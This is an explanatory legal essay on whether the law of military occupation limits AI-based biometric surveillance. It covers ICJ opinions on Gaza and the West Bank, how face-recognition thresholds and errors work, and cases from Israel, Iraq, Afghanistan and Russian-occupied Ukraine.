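# Does the law of occupation limit AI surveillance and biometric data collection?

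## What counts as an occupation, and how does an AI biometric system work?

Military occupation is rule over a territory by a foreign army whose state has no sovereignty there. The law of occupation, a branch of international humanitarian law, binds that state, which lawyers call the occupying power. The law's two main texts are the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. Both were written before governments used computers to keep identity and police records.

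Armies now use biometric systems, which recognise people by their face, fingerprints, irises or gait. The United States and its partners used them widely in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Israel reportedly uses them in the occupied Palestinian territory, according to Zwanenburg (2026), in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*. Whether the law of occupation limits these systems depends first on whether the territory counts as occupied, and then on what the systems do with people's biometric data.

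### When territory is occupied

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, territory is occupied when it is actually under a hostile army's authority, and the occupation extends only as far as that authority "has been established and can be exercised". Lawyers call this effective control. The test is factual, so an army can become an occupier without announcing it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, found in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* that an occupier's powers and duties do not depend on how the occupation came about.

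The same opinion is based on the premise that occupation is temporary. The occupier has limited powers to meet military necessity and must administer the territory for the benefit of the people who live there. Israel had held the Palestinian territory for more than 57 years when the judges wrote, and they rejected the idea that time widens an occupier's powers or lightens its duties. Under Article 6 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, some obligations end a year after military operations close, but the judges found from the conference records that the drafters had expected local authorities to be largely governing again by then, so the obligations continue where they are not.

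The Convention mainly covers "protected persons", whom Article 4 defines as people in the hands of a party to the conflict, or of an occupying power, of which they are not nationals, with some exceptions for citizens of allied states. People are in an occupying power's hands if they live in the territory it occupies, even if they are not under arrest. Captured soldiers fall under the Third Geneva Convention instead. Because the occupier's own citizens are not protected persons, an Israeli settler and a Palestinian who walk past the same camera in the West Bank have different standing under the Convention, although human rights law covers them both.

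The Hague Regulations are customary law, so they bind states whether or not they signed. The Fourth Geneva Convention supplements them and applies to any territory occupied in an armed conflict between states that are parties to it. Israel long argued that the Convention did not formally apply in the West Bank and Gaza because neither Jordan nor Egypt had been sovereign there. The ICJ found it sufficient that all three states were parties when war broke out in 1967. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, binds as a treaty only the states that joined it, but in a later opinion, ICJ (2025), the court counted some of its provisions among Israel's customary obligations. Article 47 of the Convention prevents local leaders from signing its protections away, and the ICJ took that rule into account when it interpreted the Oslo Accords of the 1990s, which gave Palestinian authorities some powers in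 parts of the West Bank.

### Three bodies of law

International humanitarian law generally applies only in armed conflict and occupation, and an act normally needs some link to the conflict to fall under it. Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, thinks the systematic collection of facial images by an occupier's authorities arguably qualifies, because the people photographed are in the occupier's power. He reads the law as allowing, and in some circumstances requiring, armies to gather information on the enemy and its population. Other rules limit this, including the duty to respect protected persons.

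Human rights law sets out what a state owes to people within its jurisdiction. The most relevant treaty here is the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy in Article 17. The ICJ has held that human rights treaties continue to apply during armed conflict and occupation, and that they cover a state's actions abroad in the exercise of its jurisdiction, particularly in occupied territory. When a human rights rule conflicts with a rule of humanitarian law, lawyers often invoke *lex specialis*, the principle that the more specific rule prevails over the more general one or guides its interpretation.

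Data protection law governs how organisations collect, store, use and pass on information about identifiable people. It applies even without an intrusion into someone's private life. Most of it is domestic legislation, though the best-known exception is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Data protection law is the most detailed law on handling data, but it is also the least certain to apply to an occupying army, because the GDPR does not in principle extend to military operations and national laws commonly exempt processing for national security.

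### Gaza after 2005

Gaza is the hard case for Article 42 because Israel, which took the Strip in 1967, had withdrawn its army and removed its settlements by 2005. Israel claims that it no longer occupies the territory. The Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* compares that claim with the ICJ's 2024 opinion.

Israel has a serious argument that it was no longer a full occupier of Gaza after it withdrew. No Israeli administration ran Gaza's towns after that, and from 2007 Hamas did. An occupier has to keep public order, which is difficult in a place it has left. Pearce argues in *A Binary in Crisis* that treating Israel as a full occupier would imply that it had to enforce law and order in Gaza.

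The powers that Israel kept count against this. United Nations inquiries, which the ICJ quoted at length, recorded that Israel controlled the airspace, territorial waters and land crossings, maintained a no-go zone inside the boundary fence, and conducted constant surveillance flights, many with drones. Israel also controlled the population registry for Gaza and the West Bank. Nobody could issue or change a Palestinian identity card without Israeli approval. Only passport holders could cross into Egypt at Rafah, and only people on the registry could get a passport.

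The judges reasoned that a state becomes an occupying power only once it has placed foreign territory under its effective control. It can then keep that control without soldiers on the ground, provided it can still enforce its authority, if necessary by sending troops back within a reasonable time. They based this second point partly on a 1948 judgment of an American military tribunal at Nuremberg. They added that an occupier that withdraws may still have duties, to the extent that it can exercise, and does exercise, elements of authority in place of the local government. They concluded that withdrawing from Gaza had not entirely released Israel from its obligations, which remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control".

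The Court's own list of elements of authority covered the land, sea and air borders, the movement of people and goods, import and export taxes, and the buffer zone. In 2025 it restated the list and added telecommunications and electricity. The registry and the surveillance flights appear in the UN reports but in neither list. The lists are only illustrative, so the omission proves little. Still, the ICJ's lists offer little support for the claim that watching a population is by itself an element of authority.

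Lawyers call this way of matching duties to retained powers the functional approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, had already argued for it. Grote (2024), in *The Janus Face of ‘Effective Control’*, welcomes the result but objects to the wording. Effective control used to be all or nothing, and a state that had it bore every duty of an occupier. The ICJ used the phrase in that sense when explaining how an occupation begins, but treated it as a matter of degree when describing Gaza. Grote fears that a state acting in bad faith could exploit this inconsistency. After completely displacing a government, it might decline to run the hospitals and then claim that it exercises no authority over health care.

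The 2025 opinion, on Israel's duties towards UN aid work, did not remove the ambiguity. A few participants disputed that Israel occupies Gaza. The judges recalled their earlier finding and pointed to Israel's increased control since then. The law professor Raphaël van Steenberghe observes in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion* that they called Israel an occupying power in Gaza but did not expressly describe Gaza as occupied territory. In his reading, the 2024 opinion could also mean that the occupation ended in 2005 but left some duties in place, just as a state must still treat its detainees humanely after a war ends. By 2025 the Court seemed to assume that the occupation had never ended and that only the scope of the duties varied. He adds that applying the functional approach to a continuing occupation remains highly controversial.

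There was dissent on the facts too. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde wrote that the Court lacked sufficiently reliable evidence of how much control Israel then exercised, according to *ICJ’s flawed Advisory Opinion on Israel’s obligations in Gaza*, an article by the advocacy group Christians for Israel. Advisory opinions carry legal and political weight but are not binding, as the Cyprus Mail noted in *ICJ rules Israel obliged to support UN relief efforts in Gaza* (2025).

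The West Bank is much easier to classify. Israeli forces are present there, and the ICJ has treated it as occupied since its 2004 opinion on the separation wall.

### Can surveillance alone amount to occupation?

An army with cameras, drones and access to the telephone network can learn a great deal about a place without being there. In *Automating occupation*, a study of Israeli facial recognition, Talbot (2021) warns that the technology may entrench an occupier's control while making that control less visible, more remote and less reliant on troops.

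Surveillance alone seems very unlikely to begin an occupation. Grote reads the ICJ as requiring physical presence at the outset. Without that requirement, a powerful state would, absurdly, be occupying every neighbour it could invade quickly. Grote also wrote a scenario on data collection for the Cyber Law Toolkit, a set of legal hypotheticals about cyber operations. ComplexDiscovery's *Data collection in occupied territory* summarises the scenario's analysis, which is that effective control is generally difficult to establish by cyber means alone because occupation is a territorial notion.

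Whether surveillance can keep an existing occupation going is less settled. The ICJ's test depends on the capacity to enforce, which a sensor alone does not provide. A drone may spot someone breaking a curfew, but somebody has to be able to go and make the arrest. If troops are an hour away, however, good surveillance lets them know where to go, and a much smaller force can hold the same territory. The surveillance is then part of the evidence that the occupier kept control after withdrawing.

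Under the functional approach, an occupier's duties follow from authority exercised in place of the local government. If a state's intelligence agency records phone calls from across the border, it is spying, but the local government still governs. If the same state decides who gets an identity card there, it is doing the local government's job. On the ICJ's reasoning, it should then have some of an occupier's duties, even without soldiers present. The court has not applied this reasoning to a biometric database, but a database that determines who may pass a crossing or receive a permit looks much closer to the identity card example than to the phone recording.

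### How a biometric system works

Biometrics means the automated recognition of people from their biological and behavioural characteristics, such as faces, fingerprints, irises, hand veins, voices, gait and DNA. The following example traces the process for a man whom soldiers stop at a checkpoint.

An AI biometric system begins with enrolment, in which a soldier photographs a person's face or scans their fingers, and usually enters a name and other details. The person doesn't have to cooperate, since a camera can capture their face from a distance and investigators can lift a fingerprint they left on an object.

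Software then converts the image into a template, a compact numerical description of its distinctive features. In a modern face recognition system, the template is a long list of numbers. Developers train the system to produce similar lists from pictures of the same person and very different lists from pictures of different people. The operator links the template to the man's name and file and stores it in a database, in the same format as the others so that the software can compare them. Many operators also keep the original photograph.

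Weeks later a camera catches a face. The system makes a new template and compares it with a stored one. The result is a similarity score, *s*, and hardly ever a perfect fit, because light, angle, age and the sensor all change the picture. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, *t*. If *s* ≥ *t*, the system reports a match. It can go wrong in two ways:

- a false match, when two different people score at or above *t*;
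- a miss, or false non-match, when two samples from one person score below *t*.

Raising the threshold *t* makes false matches rarer and misses more common, and lowering it does the opposite. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 1,000 pairs of different people, with each pair scored from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 60, the system misses 10 of the same-person pairs and wrongly matches 50 of the others. At 80, it makes only 2 false matches but misses 80 same-person pairs. Better pictures or a better model can reduce both errors, but changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. An army that most wants to avoid missing a wanted man will prefer a low threshold, and more residents who resemble him will then be searched and arrested.

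The comparison can serve two purposes. In verification, the man presents an identity card and the system checks his face against the one template recorded for that card. This is a one-to-one comparison, and it can work without a central database if the card carries the template. In identification, he presents no card, and the system searches all the stored templates to find out who he is. This is a one-to-many comparison, and every additional record adds another chance of a false match.

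Identification also gives operators a reason to collect more data, because a system can identify only people already enrolled in it. Zwanenburg quotes William Buhrow, who wrote a book on military biometrics and wants data collected "at every possible point" where American or allied forces meet the local population.

In the last step, the army may share records with another unit, agency or state, or let them search its database. Some multinational operations use what Zwanenburg and two co-authors call "ping and ring" networks. One state sends its partners a template or fingerprint as a query. If a partner's database holds a match, the partner replies with only a reference number and a contact, and the two states then decide whether to exchange the file. By then, the querying state has already disclosed the biometric data in its query.

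### What machine learning adds

Older fingerprint software compared features that engineers had chosen in advance, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits. Machine learning systems learn from large collections of examples which features distinguish one person from another. Most use neural networks, layered programs that detect simple patterns first and then combine them. The improvement is largest when the images are poor. Fingerprint matching is now more reliable on ageing or damaged skin, and faces no longer have to be photographed straight on, so a camera above a street can recognise people who have not stopped in front of it.

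Machine learning also makes it practical to combine several characteristics, such as face and gait, in a single decision. These multimodal systems tend to be more accurate, but they take more personal information from each person. Machine learning speeds up searches of very large databases too, which used to require enormous computing power. These gains matter more to an occupier in combination, because an army that can recognise people as they pass and search millions of records quickly no longer has to choose whom to check.

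An AI biometric system can do well in testing but badly in the field if the people or conditions there differ from its training data. Zwanenburg gives the example of a face recognition system trained mainly on white faces and then used in an operation in Africa. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, imitate a voice or face with generated media, or wear glasses with a pattern designed to confuse the model. Soldiers may trust a reported match even when other information contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

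No treaty specifically regulates the military use of biometrics. The EU's AI Act regulates biometric systems but exempts those supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawyers therefore have to apply general law written before these systems existed. The ICRC did some of that work in its 2025 Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, an influential but non-binding guide. According to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC starts from the principle that existing rules cover new technologies. It concludes that any collection of biometric information must be "proportionate to a legitimate purpose", with protection that matches the sensitivity of the data. That passage concerns internees, people the occupier holds in custody, so arguments about the rest of the population have to start from other articles.

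## How have armies used biometrics on populations under their control?

The United States published manuals and figures on its biometric programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan. Israel and Russia have disclosed very little about theirs, so outsiders rely on leaked documents and accounts from soldiers and people who were filmed. That evidence reveals much more about how armies collect biometric data than about how they use it.

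### Israel in the West Bank and East Jerusalem

Israel registered Palestinians long before it could recognise their faces automatically. A few months after capturing the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, it held a census there that became the basis of the population registry. Human Rights Watch (2012), in *"Forget About Him, He's Not Here"*, estimated that the census left out at least 270,000 Palestinians who were then outside the territory. The identity cards that depend on the registry carry a photograph, so they also gave the army a large collection of faces linked to names.

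Some crossings into Israel introduced face recognition to check cards more quickly. NPR reported in 2019 that Palestinian workers at the Qalandia crossing, north of Jerusalem, put a card on a reader, looked into a camera, and got through much faster than before. This is verification, the one-to-one comparison. The workers know their faces are being scanned and have applied for the permit, although someone who needs the job can hardly refuse.

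Blue Wolf, a smartphone app that Israeli soldiers have used in the West Bank since about 2020, works without a card or the person's cooperation. According to Shezaf, who summarised a 2021 Washington Post investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, a soldier photographs someone's face, the software compares it with a database, and the app shows whether to detain the person. Soldiers in Hebron competed to take pictures. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) attributes the competition partly to the app, which ranks military units by the number of pictures they take. Commanders also told soldiers to register as many Palestinians as possible and to demonstrate the army's presence, according to Amnesty, which cites Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans who collect testimony from other soldiers.

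Those orders matter to the legal question because a soldier trying to photograph as many people as possible has no reason to ask whether he suspects any of them of anything.

The app draws on a larger database called Wolf Pack. Former soldiers told the Washington Post that it held profiles of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. If they were right, the profile matters at least as much as the face scan, because a match opens a file that other agencies have been filling for years. A Palestinian activist in Hebron told Amnesty International that when a soldier scans a face, "suddenly their behaviour towards us changes, because they see all the information."

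Red Wolf runs an identification (one-to-many) search on everyone who has to use a checkpoint where it is installed, so soldiers no longer have to choose whom to photograph. Witnesses told Amnesty that they first encountered it in 2022 at Checkpoint 56 in Hebron, where Palestinians pass through two turnstiles under at least 24 cameras. The checkpoint is in H2, the part of the city under Israeli military control, where about 33,000 Palestinians and some 850 Israeli settlers live. Settlers don't have to use the checkpoint, but many Palestinians there must pass through it to reach work, school, relatives or a doctor. Amnesty found that the system records people who never knowingly registered, that its databases contain only Palestinians, and that the search result helps determine whether a person may enter or leave a neighbourhood.

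The police run the cameras in East Jerusalem. Israel has annexed the area and applies its own law there, but the ICJ treats it as occupied. The police system in the Old City, Mabat 2000, is a network of video cameras with facial recognition. Amnesty reports that it lets the authorities identify protesters and follow Palestinians as they go about their day. Amnesty could not establish with certainty which companies supplied the recognition software.

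Amnesty's researchers visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022, interviewed families and activists, counted cameras, and obtained soldiers' testimony through other organisations. They decided at the outset not to approach Israeli officials, citing the risk of leaks and danger to their staff. Amnesty wrote to the Israeli government on 19 April 2023 but had received no answer when it published. Soldiers and residents describe the same equipment, which is strong evidence that the systems exist. But the soldiers' accounts are not fully independent of each other, because the Washington Post also drew partly on testimony that Breaking the Silence had gathered. None of these sources could inspect the software, so they provide little evidence about error rates, how long the army keeps the data, or who else can search it.

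Israel's official justification is security, stated in very general terms. The army told the Washington Post in 2021 that it carries out routine security operations to fight terrorism and improve the quality of life of Palestinians in the West Bank, and that it could not comment on its operational capabilities. Amnesty accepts that some Israeli policies may have been designed for legitimate security aims, but considers their application grossly disproportionate and discriminatory, and concludes that security does not drive the use of face recognition. That last conclusion goes further than the evidence about the technology. Palestinians have carried out attacks in Hebron, and identifying wanted men at checkpoints has an obvious security use. Amnesty's argument about the design is stronger, because an app that rewards soldiers for the number of faces they collect is hard to explain as a search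 for particular suspects.

In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the army's leadership to refuse further service in operations against Palestinians. They wrote that the unit collected private information about people with no connection to violence, and that Israel used it for political persecution and to recruit informers. In interviews, some of them gave sexual orientation, illness and money trouble as examples of useful information. The army replied that it had no record of the specific violations and questioned why the signatories had gone to the press before their commanders. The letter concerned intercepted communications rather than facial recognition, and it gave few verifiable cases, but it is still the best evidence from inside the intelligence service that information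 on ordinary residents was useful for reasons other than stopping attacks.

Some new AI systems in the West Bank are not biometric. In September 2026 the Israeli army began extending one called Yanai to more of its operations rooms there, a year after first using it in the Ephraim regional brigade. Yanai takes in data from cameras, thermal sensors, radar and drones, detects unusual movement, and sends the coordinates straight to soldiers and patrol vehicles. Its targets include people planting explosives, throwing stones or trying to enter a guarded area. This account comes from Девятый канал's *Заметил угрозу — сразу направил силы* (2026), a report by Israel's Russian-language Channel 9 that cites the Israeli broadcaster N12 and quotes an army representative. He said the system was meant to shorten the time between spotting a threat and reaching it, while preserving normal life for the region's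 residents.

That report does not mention face recognition. Yanai detects behaviour and does not need to identify anyone, so a rule on biometric data might not cover it. It stores a digital record of each incident, which the army uses to find recurring patterns. If the army ran the same footage through a face search, the distinction between detecting behaviour and identifying people would disappear, but no evidence so far shows that the army does this.

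### Face recognition in Gaza

People who passed through Israeli checkpoints in Gaza described face scans soon after ground forces entered in October 2023. On 23 November, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers had ordered displaced Palestinians to show their identity cards and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". The Lieber Institute quotes this passage in an analysis of civilian protection in Gaza. The UN's caution was reasonable because people at a checkpoint can't tell from seeing a camera whether it uses facial recognition.

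Israeli officials, speaking anonymously, confirmed the use of face recognition in Gaza to the New York Times for an investigation published in March 2024. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, Unit 8200 was ordered to draw up a "hit list" of the Hamas members who took part, and it searched security footage and videos Hamas had posted online. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, which recounts the investigation, reports that the Israeli company Corsight was then brought in to create a face recognition programme in Gaza. As the ground offensive continued, the army increasingly used the programme to look for anyone who might have links to Hamas or other armed groups, according to Israel Hayom's (2024) report on the same investigation. Within months, the programme's purpose had widened from identifying the perpetrators of one attack to identifying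 a category of people that could include a large part of the population.

Officers also used Google Photos, a consumer product. They told the New York Times that Corsight's software worked poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and that Google's worked better. A Google spokesman told The Intercept (2024) that the product groups similar faces so that users can label them, and that it does not supply identities for unknown people. Both accounts can be true, because once an officer has labelled pictures of a known suspect with a name, the software can find the same face in a new crowd scene.

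The best-known mistake concerns the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained in November 2023 as he tried to leave for Egypt. Israeli intelligence sources told the New York Times that a camera had captured his face and that the software had wrongly matched him to a list of wanted people. The army said instead that it had taken him for questioning because of intelligence about contacts between several civilians and terrorist organisations. The Jerusalem Post reported that soldiers told him on his release that his interrogation had been a mistake. He recalled that the soldiers had known his full name before he spoke, which is consistent with a face search but does not prove one. The army's explanation does not rule out a false match, which could have linked him to somebody else's file.

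The New York Times reported other wrongful identifications, and the Lieber Institute cites whistleblower testimony that the system wrongly flagged people, leading to arrests and interrogations. These accounts do not establish how often the system failed. That would require knowing how many people were scanned and how many were wrongly stopped, and the army has not published either figure.

Intelligence sources told the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that surveillance of all Gaza's residents produced more data than the Israeli army's servers could hold. Responsible Statecraft carried one source's account of working with two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to Amazon's cloud. The sources said the cloud gave the army "endless storage" for intelligence on almost everyone in Gaza.

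### The Rolling Stone photographs

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents and interviews with military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, in early 2024 a department called Rolling Stone told Amazon about the upload and said it planned to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, for a face recognition project.

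The department is named after the database it runs, which holds identity-card photographs and records of personal details, relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings for millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. This list of contents comes from NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the investigation. If the uploaded pictures came from this database, the army reused photographs that people had provided to get identity cards, perhaps years before anyone considered searching them with AI.

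The Guardian's reporters found that soldiers had photographed Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza after the ground invasion, but they could not establish whether the upload included those pictures. ynet's Hebrew summary, *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), pointed out that the Guardian had not reproduced the documents in its article, so readers cannot check the wording. The figure of 3.5 million does not show how many people are affected, because it counts photographs and one person may appear in several. More than five million Palestinians live in Gaza and the West Bank.

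It is also unclear whether the system ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest that credits Haaretz. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the army had reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to identify both hostages and people suspected of terrorism. But according to Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, the Guardian's article ties Rekognition to the search for hostages and says only that the army used "facial recognition technology" on suspects, without naming the product. Even if the army tried Rekognition on pictures of hostages, that would not show that soldiers ever searched the 3.5 million photographs to decide whom to stop.

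Truzman writes for HonestReporting, a group that criticises coverage of Israel, and he used Rekognition himself to help identify three men involved in the 7 October attack. Several of his objections are sound. The false matches reported in March 2024 came from the programme that used Corsight and Google Photos, so they are not evidence about Rekognition. The Guardian also did not report how much weight a match carried or what further evidence the army required. Amazon says that even a similarity score of 99 per cent does not guarantee a match. For public safety uses, it recommends a threshold of at least 99 per cent and a human check before anyone acts on the result. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, similarly notes that the documents do not establish the threshold, the human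 review or a link to any particular arrest.

These gaps matter because the collection is so large. If the software wrongly matched only one in every million pairs of faces it compared, a search through 3.5 million photographs would still return three or four wrong people on average, and a human reviewer would have to reject all of them. The actual error rate depends partly on the match threshold the army chose, which nobody outside the army knows.

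The reporters' other work is another reason for some care. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham also made *NAZA*, a documentary that accuses Israel of deliberately killing civilians in Gaza with the help of AI, and the Guardian noted this at the end of the article. That does not make the documents false, and the army did not deny the upload. It told The Jerusalem Post only that it would not discuss services or contracts connected with its operations. The reporting supports the claim that a military department moved a very large set of Palestinian faces to a commercial service to analyse them, but it does not show what the army did with the results.

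### The United States in Iraq

The largest military collection of biometrics, covering about three million people, took place in Iraq, mostly after the occupation had formally ended. The UN Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Resolution 1483 of May 2003. The occupation authority handed power to an Iraqi government on 28 June 2004. American troops stayed until the end of 2011 with that government's consent, first under a Security Council mandate and from 2009 under a bilateral agreement. Some lawyers doubted that a formal handover could end the occupation while 130,000 American soldiers remained, because the test in Article 42 of the Hague Regulations is factual.

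During the formal occupation of Iraq, American forces collected biometrics mostly from detainees and people who wanted to work on their bases. The best-known attempt to enrol a whole city came after the handover, in Fallujah, which American and Iraqi forces had captured from insurgents in November 2004. As residents returned, Marines took their fingerprints, scanned their irises and gave them the identity badges they needed to re-enter the city. By 2007 troops were also using handheld scanners and laptops to enrol Iraqis at checkpoints, at workplaces and near the sites of recent attacks.

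The official reason for collecting biometrics was that insurgents wore no uniform and lived among civilians, so fingerprints were often the only way to tell who had handled a bomb. Technicians lifted prints from the fragments, and a search could then lead to someone a patrol had enrolled months earlier. Records of people who had done nothing were useful too, because nobody knew in advance whose prints would turn up on a bomb. This is the strongest practical argument for enrolling everyone, and it sets no limit on collection. Armies also used the records to vet police recruits and control access to bases.

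In 2007, militias were killing Iraqis at roadblocks because the names on their identity cards suggested the wrong sect. That July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Privacy International and Human Rights Watch wrote to the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, warning that a biometric database could make such killings easier. An American officer who managed biometrics in Iraq told Wired the same year that the database would become a hit list in the wrong hands.

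In December 2011 the Wired reporter Spencer Ackerman wrote that the United States was leaving Iraq but keeping its database of three million Iraqis, around a tenth of the population. The New York Times had given a lower figure, 2.2 million, that July. The records outlasted both the occupation and the Iraqi government's consent to the presence of American troops. A government's consent to foreign troops takes their presence outside the law of occupation, but it does not mean that a person stopped at a checkpoint has agreed to an eye scan.

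### Afghanistan and the devices lost in 2021

Afghanistan is even weaker evidence of what an occupying power may do. If the United States and its allies occupied any of the country, they did so only for weeks or months after the invasion of October 2001. Nearly all the enrolment took place from 2002 on, when they were fighting alongside an Afghan government that had invited them to stay.

The programme was nevertheless close to what an occupier might run. The US Army's *Commander's Guide to Biometrics in Afghanistan* (2011) advised officers to identify and fully enrol everyone living in an area of operations, with face photographs, iris scans and all ten fingerprints. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that American forces had enrolled more than a million people in Afghanistan and identified about 3,000 enemy combatants through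 matches, or roughly one for every 350 people enrolled. A supporter would say that finding 3,000 dangerous men justifies a process that takes a few minutes per person, while a critic would object that nearly everyone in the database had produced no such match. The figure of 3,000 also depends on the army's own definition of an enemy combatant.

The programme had one widely reported success after more than 470 prisoners escaped through a tunnel from a prison in Kandahar in April 2011. The New York Times reported that soldiers and border guards recaptured about 35 of them within days because routine checks matched them to biometric records from the prison. Those records came from people already in custody, so the episode is much stronger evidence for enrolling prisoners than for enrolling villages.

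The Afghan government built its own databases with American help. One system, used to pay soldiers and police, held about half a million records. The United States wanted it to stop commanders from collecting pay for soldiers who did not exist. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori investigated the system for MIT Technology Review in August 2021 and found that each record had around 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit.

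The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Two days later The Intercept reported, citing current and former American military personnel, that the Taliban had seized some of the handheld HIIDE devices that American forces used to record irises, fingerprints and faces. It was unclear how much data the Taliban could get from them. Guo and Noori argued that the devices held limited data and that the Afghan government's databases were more dangerous, because they were far more detailed and the Taliban now controlled the ministries that ran them.

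The German security researcher Matthias Marx and his colleagues bought several American biometric devices on eBay. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that one of them, which cost 68 dollars, still contained the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers had last used it near Kandahar in 2012.

It is harder to establish whether the Taliban used captured data to hunt people down. Survivors of a 2016 attack on buses near Kunduz, five years before the government fell, told the Afghan police that the Taliban had used a fingerprint reader to pick out members of the security forces. Human Rights Watch warned in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled systems with sensitive data on former officials, judges and police, and it interviewed Afghans who described Taliban fighters taking fingerprints and iris scans.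 These accounts show that data collected by one army can end up with another force, but they don't prove that an American record led to any particular killing, since an informer, a neighbour or a payslip could have identified the same victim.

### Russia in occupied Ukraine

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian forces and the local authorities they controlled screened Ukrainians who wanted to leave or move around occupied areas. The screening became known as filtration, a word Russian forces had used in Chechnya in the 1990s. *"We Had No Choice"* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) describes the usual steps, based on interviews with people who went through them. Officials took people's fingerprints, photographed their faces from the front and the side, searched their phones and belongings, and asked about their political views and any ties to the Ukrainian army. People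 who passed usually received a slip of paper, which they needed at the next checkpoint. Those who aroused suspicion could be detained, and some disappeared.

Other evidence supports these accounts. In August 2022, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab used satellite images and published testimony to identify 21 sites in and around the Donetsk region, some for registration and others for holding or interrogating people. Satellite images can confirm that a camp exists but not that fingerprints were scanned there, so the evidence of biometric collection comes mainly from interviews with former residents, whose descriptions are consistent. Much less is known about which agency keeps the data and whether it uses automated face recognition on it.

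Russia publicly defended the practice at a meeting of the UN Security Council on 7 September 2022. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Ukrainians arriving in Russia went through registration, not filtration, and compared it with the procedures for Ukrainians in Poland and other European countries. The comparison is valid for part of the process, since states commonly fingerprint people who apply for asylum. But unlike refugees arriving in Poland, people who never left the occupied territory, or who had no way out except through Russia, were under the control of the army that had invaded their country.

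Russia has since made biometric checks part of its ordinary administration. It claims to have annexed Crimea in 2014 and four other Ukrainian regions in 2022, and it applies Russian law there. A decree of August 2022 let Ukrainians stay in Russia indefinitely if they gave fingerprints and a photograph and had a medical examination. Another decree, from April 2023, made residents of the four regions foreigners under Russian law if they had not taken Russian citizenship by July 2024. Since January 2025, Russia has required foreigners to register their biometric data to get a SIM card. As written, the rule covers a lifelong resident of Melitopol who has only a Ukrainian passport, although enforcement in the occupied regions may vary.

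Since October 2023, Ukrainian citizens arriving from other countries, including people trying to get home to occupied towns, have generally had to enter Russia through Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, where officers question them and search their phones. In December 2024, Sheremetyevo also became one of the first sites for a trial of compulsory fingerprinting and face photographs for arriving foreigners. Russia presents these measures as migration control. Residents of occupied areas can avoid much of this screening by taking a Russian passport, so the biometric rules add to the pressure on them to accept Russian nationality.

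### Do these practices show a shared view of the law?

State practice can create customary law if it is widespread and states follow it because they believe that the law requires or permits it. It can also guide the interpretation of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the text means. In both cases, a state's conduct is weak evidence without some sign of what the state thinks the law is, since a government may fingerprint a town only because nobody can stop it.

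Russia, the United States and Israel have rarely openly claimed a right under the Hague Regulations or the Fourth Geneva Convention to collect biometrics from an occupied population. Russia does not accept that it is an occupier, so it defends its measures as border control and domestic administration. The United States did most of its collecting in Iraq and Afghanistan while it was there with the host government's consent. Israel disputes parts of its status as an occupying power, and it declines to discuss operational capabilities when reporters ask about particular systems.

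Military manuals come closer to a legal position. The US Army's *The Law of Land Warfare*, a 1956 field manual still in force when American troops entered Baghdad, publicly stated that an occupier could restrict movement and require everyone to carry identification documents. The *Commander's Guide* of 2011 recommends much more, but it advises on operations in a country whose government had consented and does not set out what an occupying power may do.

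Other states have reacted most strongly to Russia. The United States and European governments condemned filtration at the Security Council in 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in 2025 over its conduct in Ukraine. The governments complained mainly about forced transfer, disappearance and abuse, and treated fingerprinting and phone searches as part of the process. The United States would find it difficult to argue that taking a civilian's fingerprints is unlawful in itself, because it recommended doing so for every resident of an Afghan district. The condemnations therefore support a prohibition on the abuses that filtration led to, but they do not show that states agree an occupier may not collect biometric data.

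States have collectively endorsed biometrics for counter-terrorism. Security Council Resolution 2396, adopted unanimously in 2017, requires all UN members to develop systems for collecting biometric data, including fingerprints and facial recognition, to identify terrorists, and to comply with human rights law in doing so. International law is therefore unlikely to forbid the technology itself. But the resolution does not address occupied territory, and a duty to identify terrorists does not authorise states to collect biometric data from everyone else.

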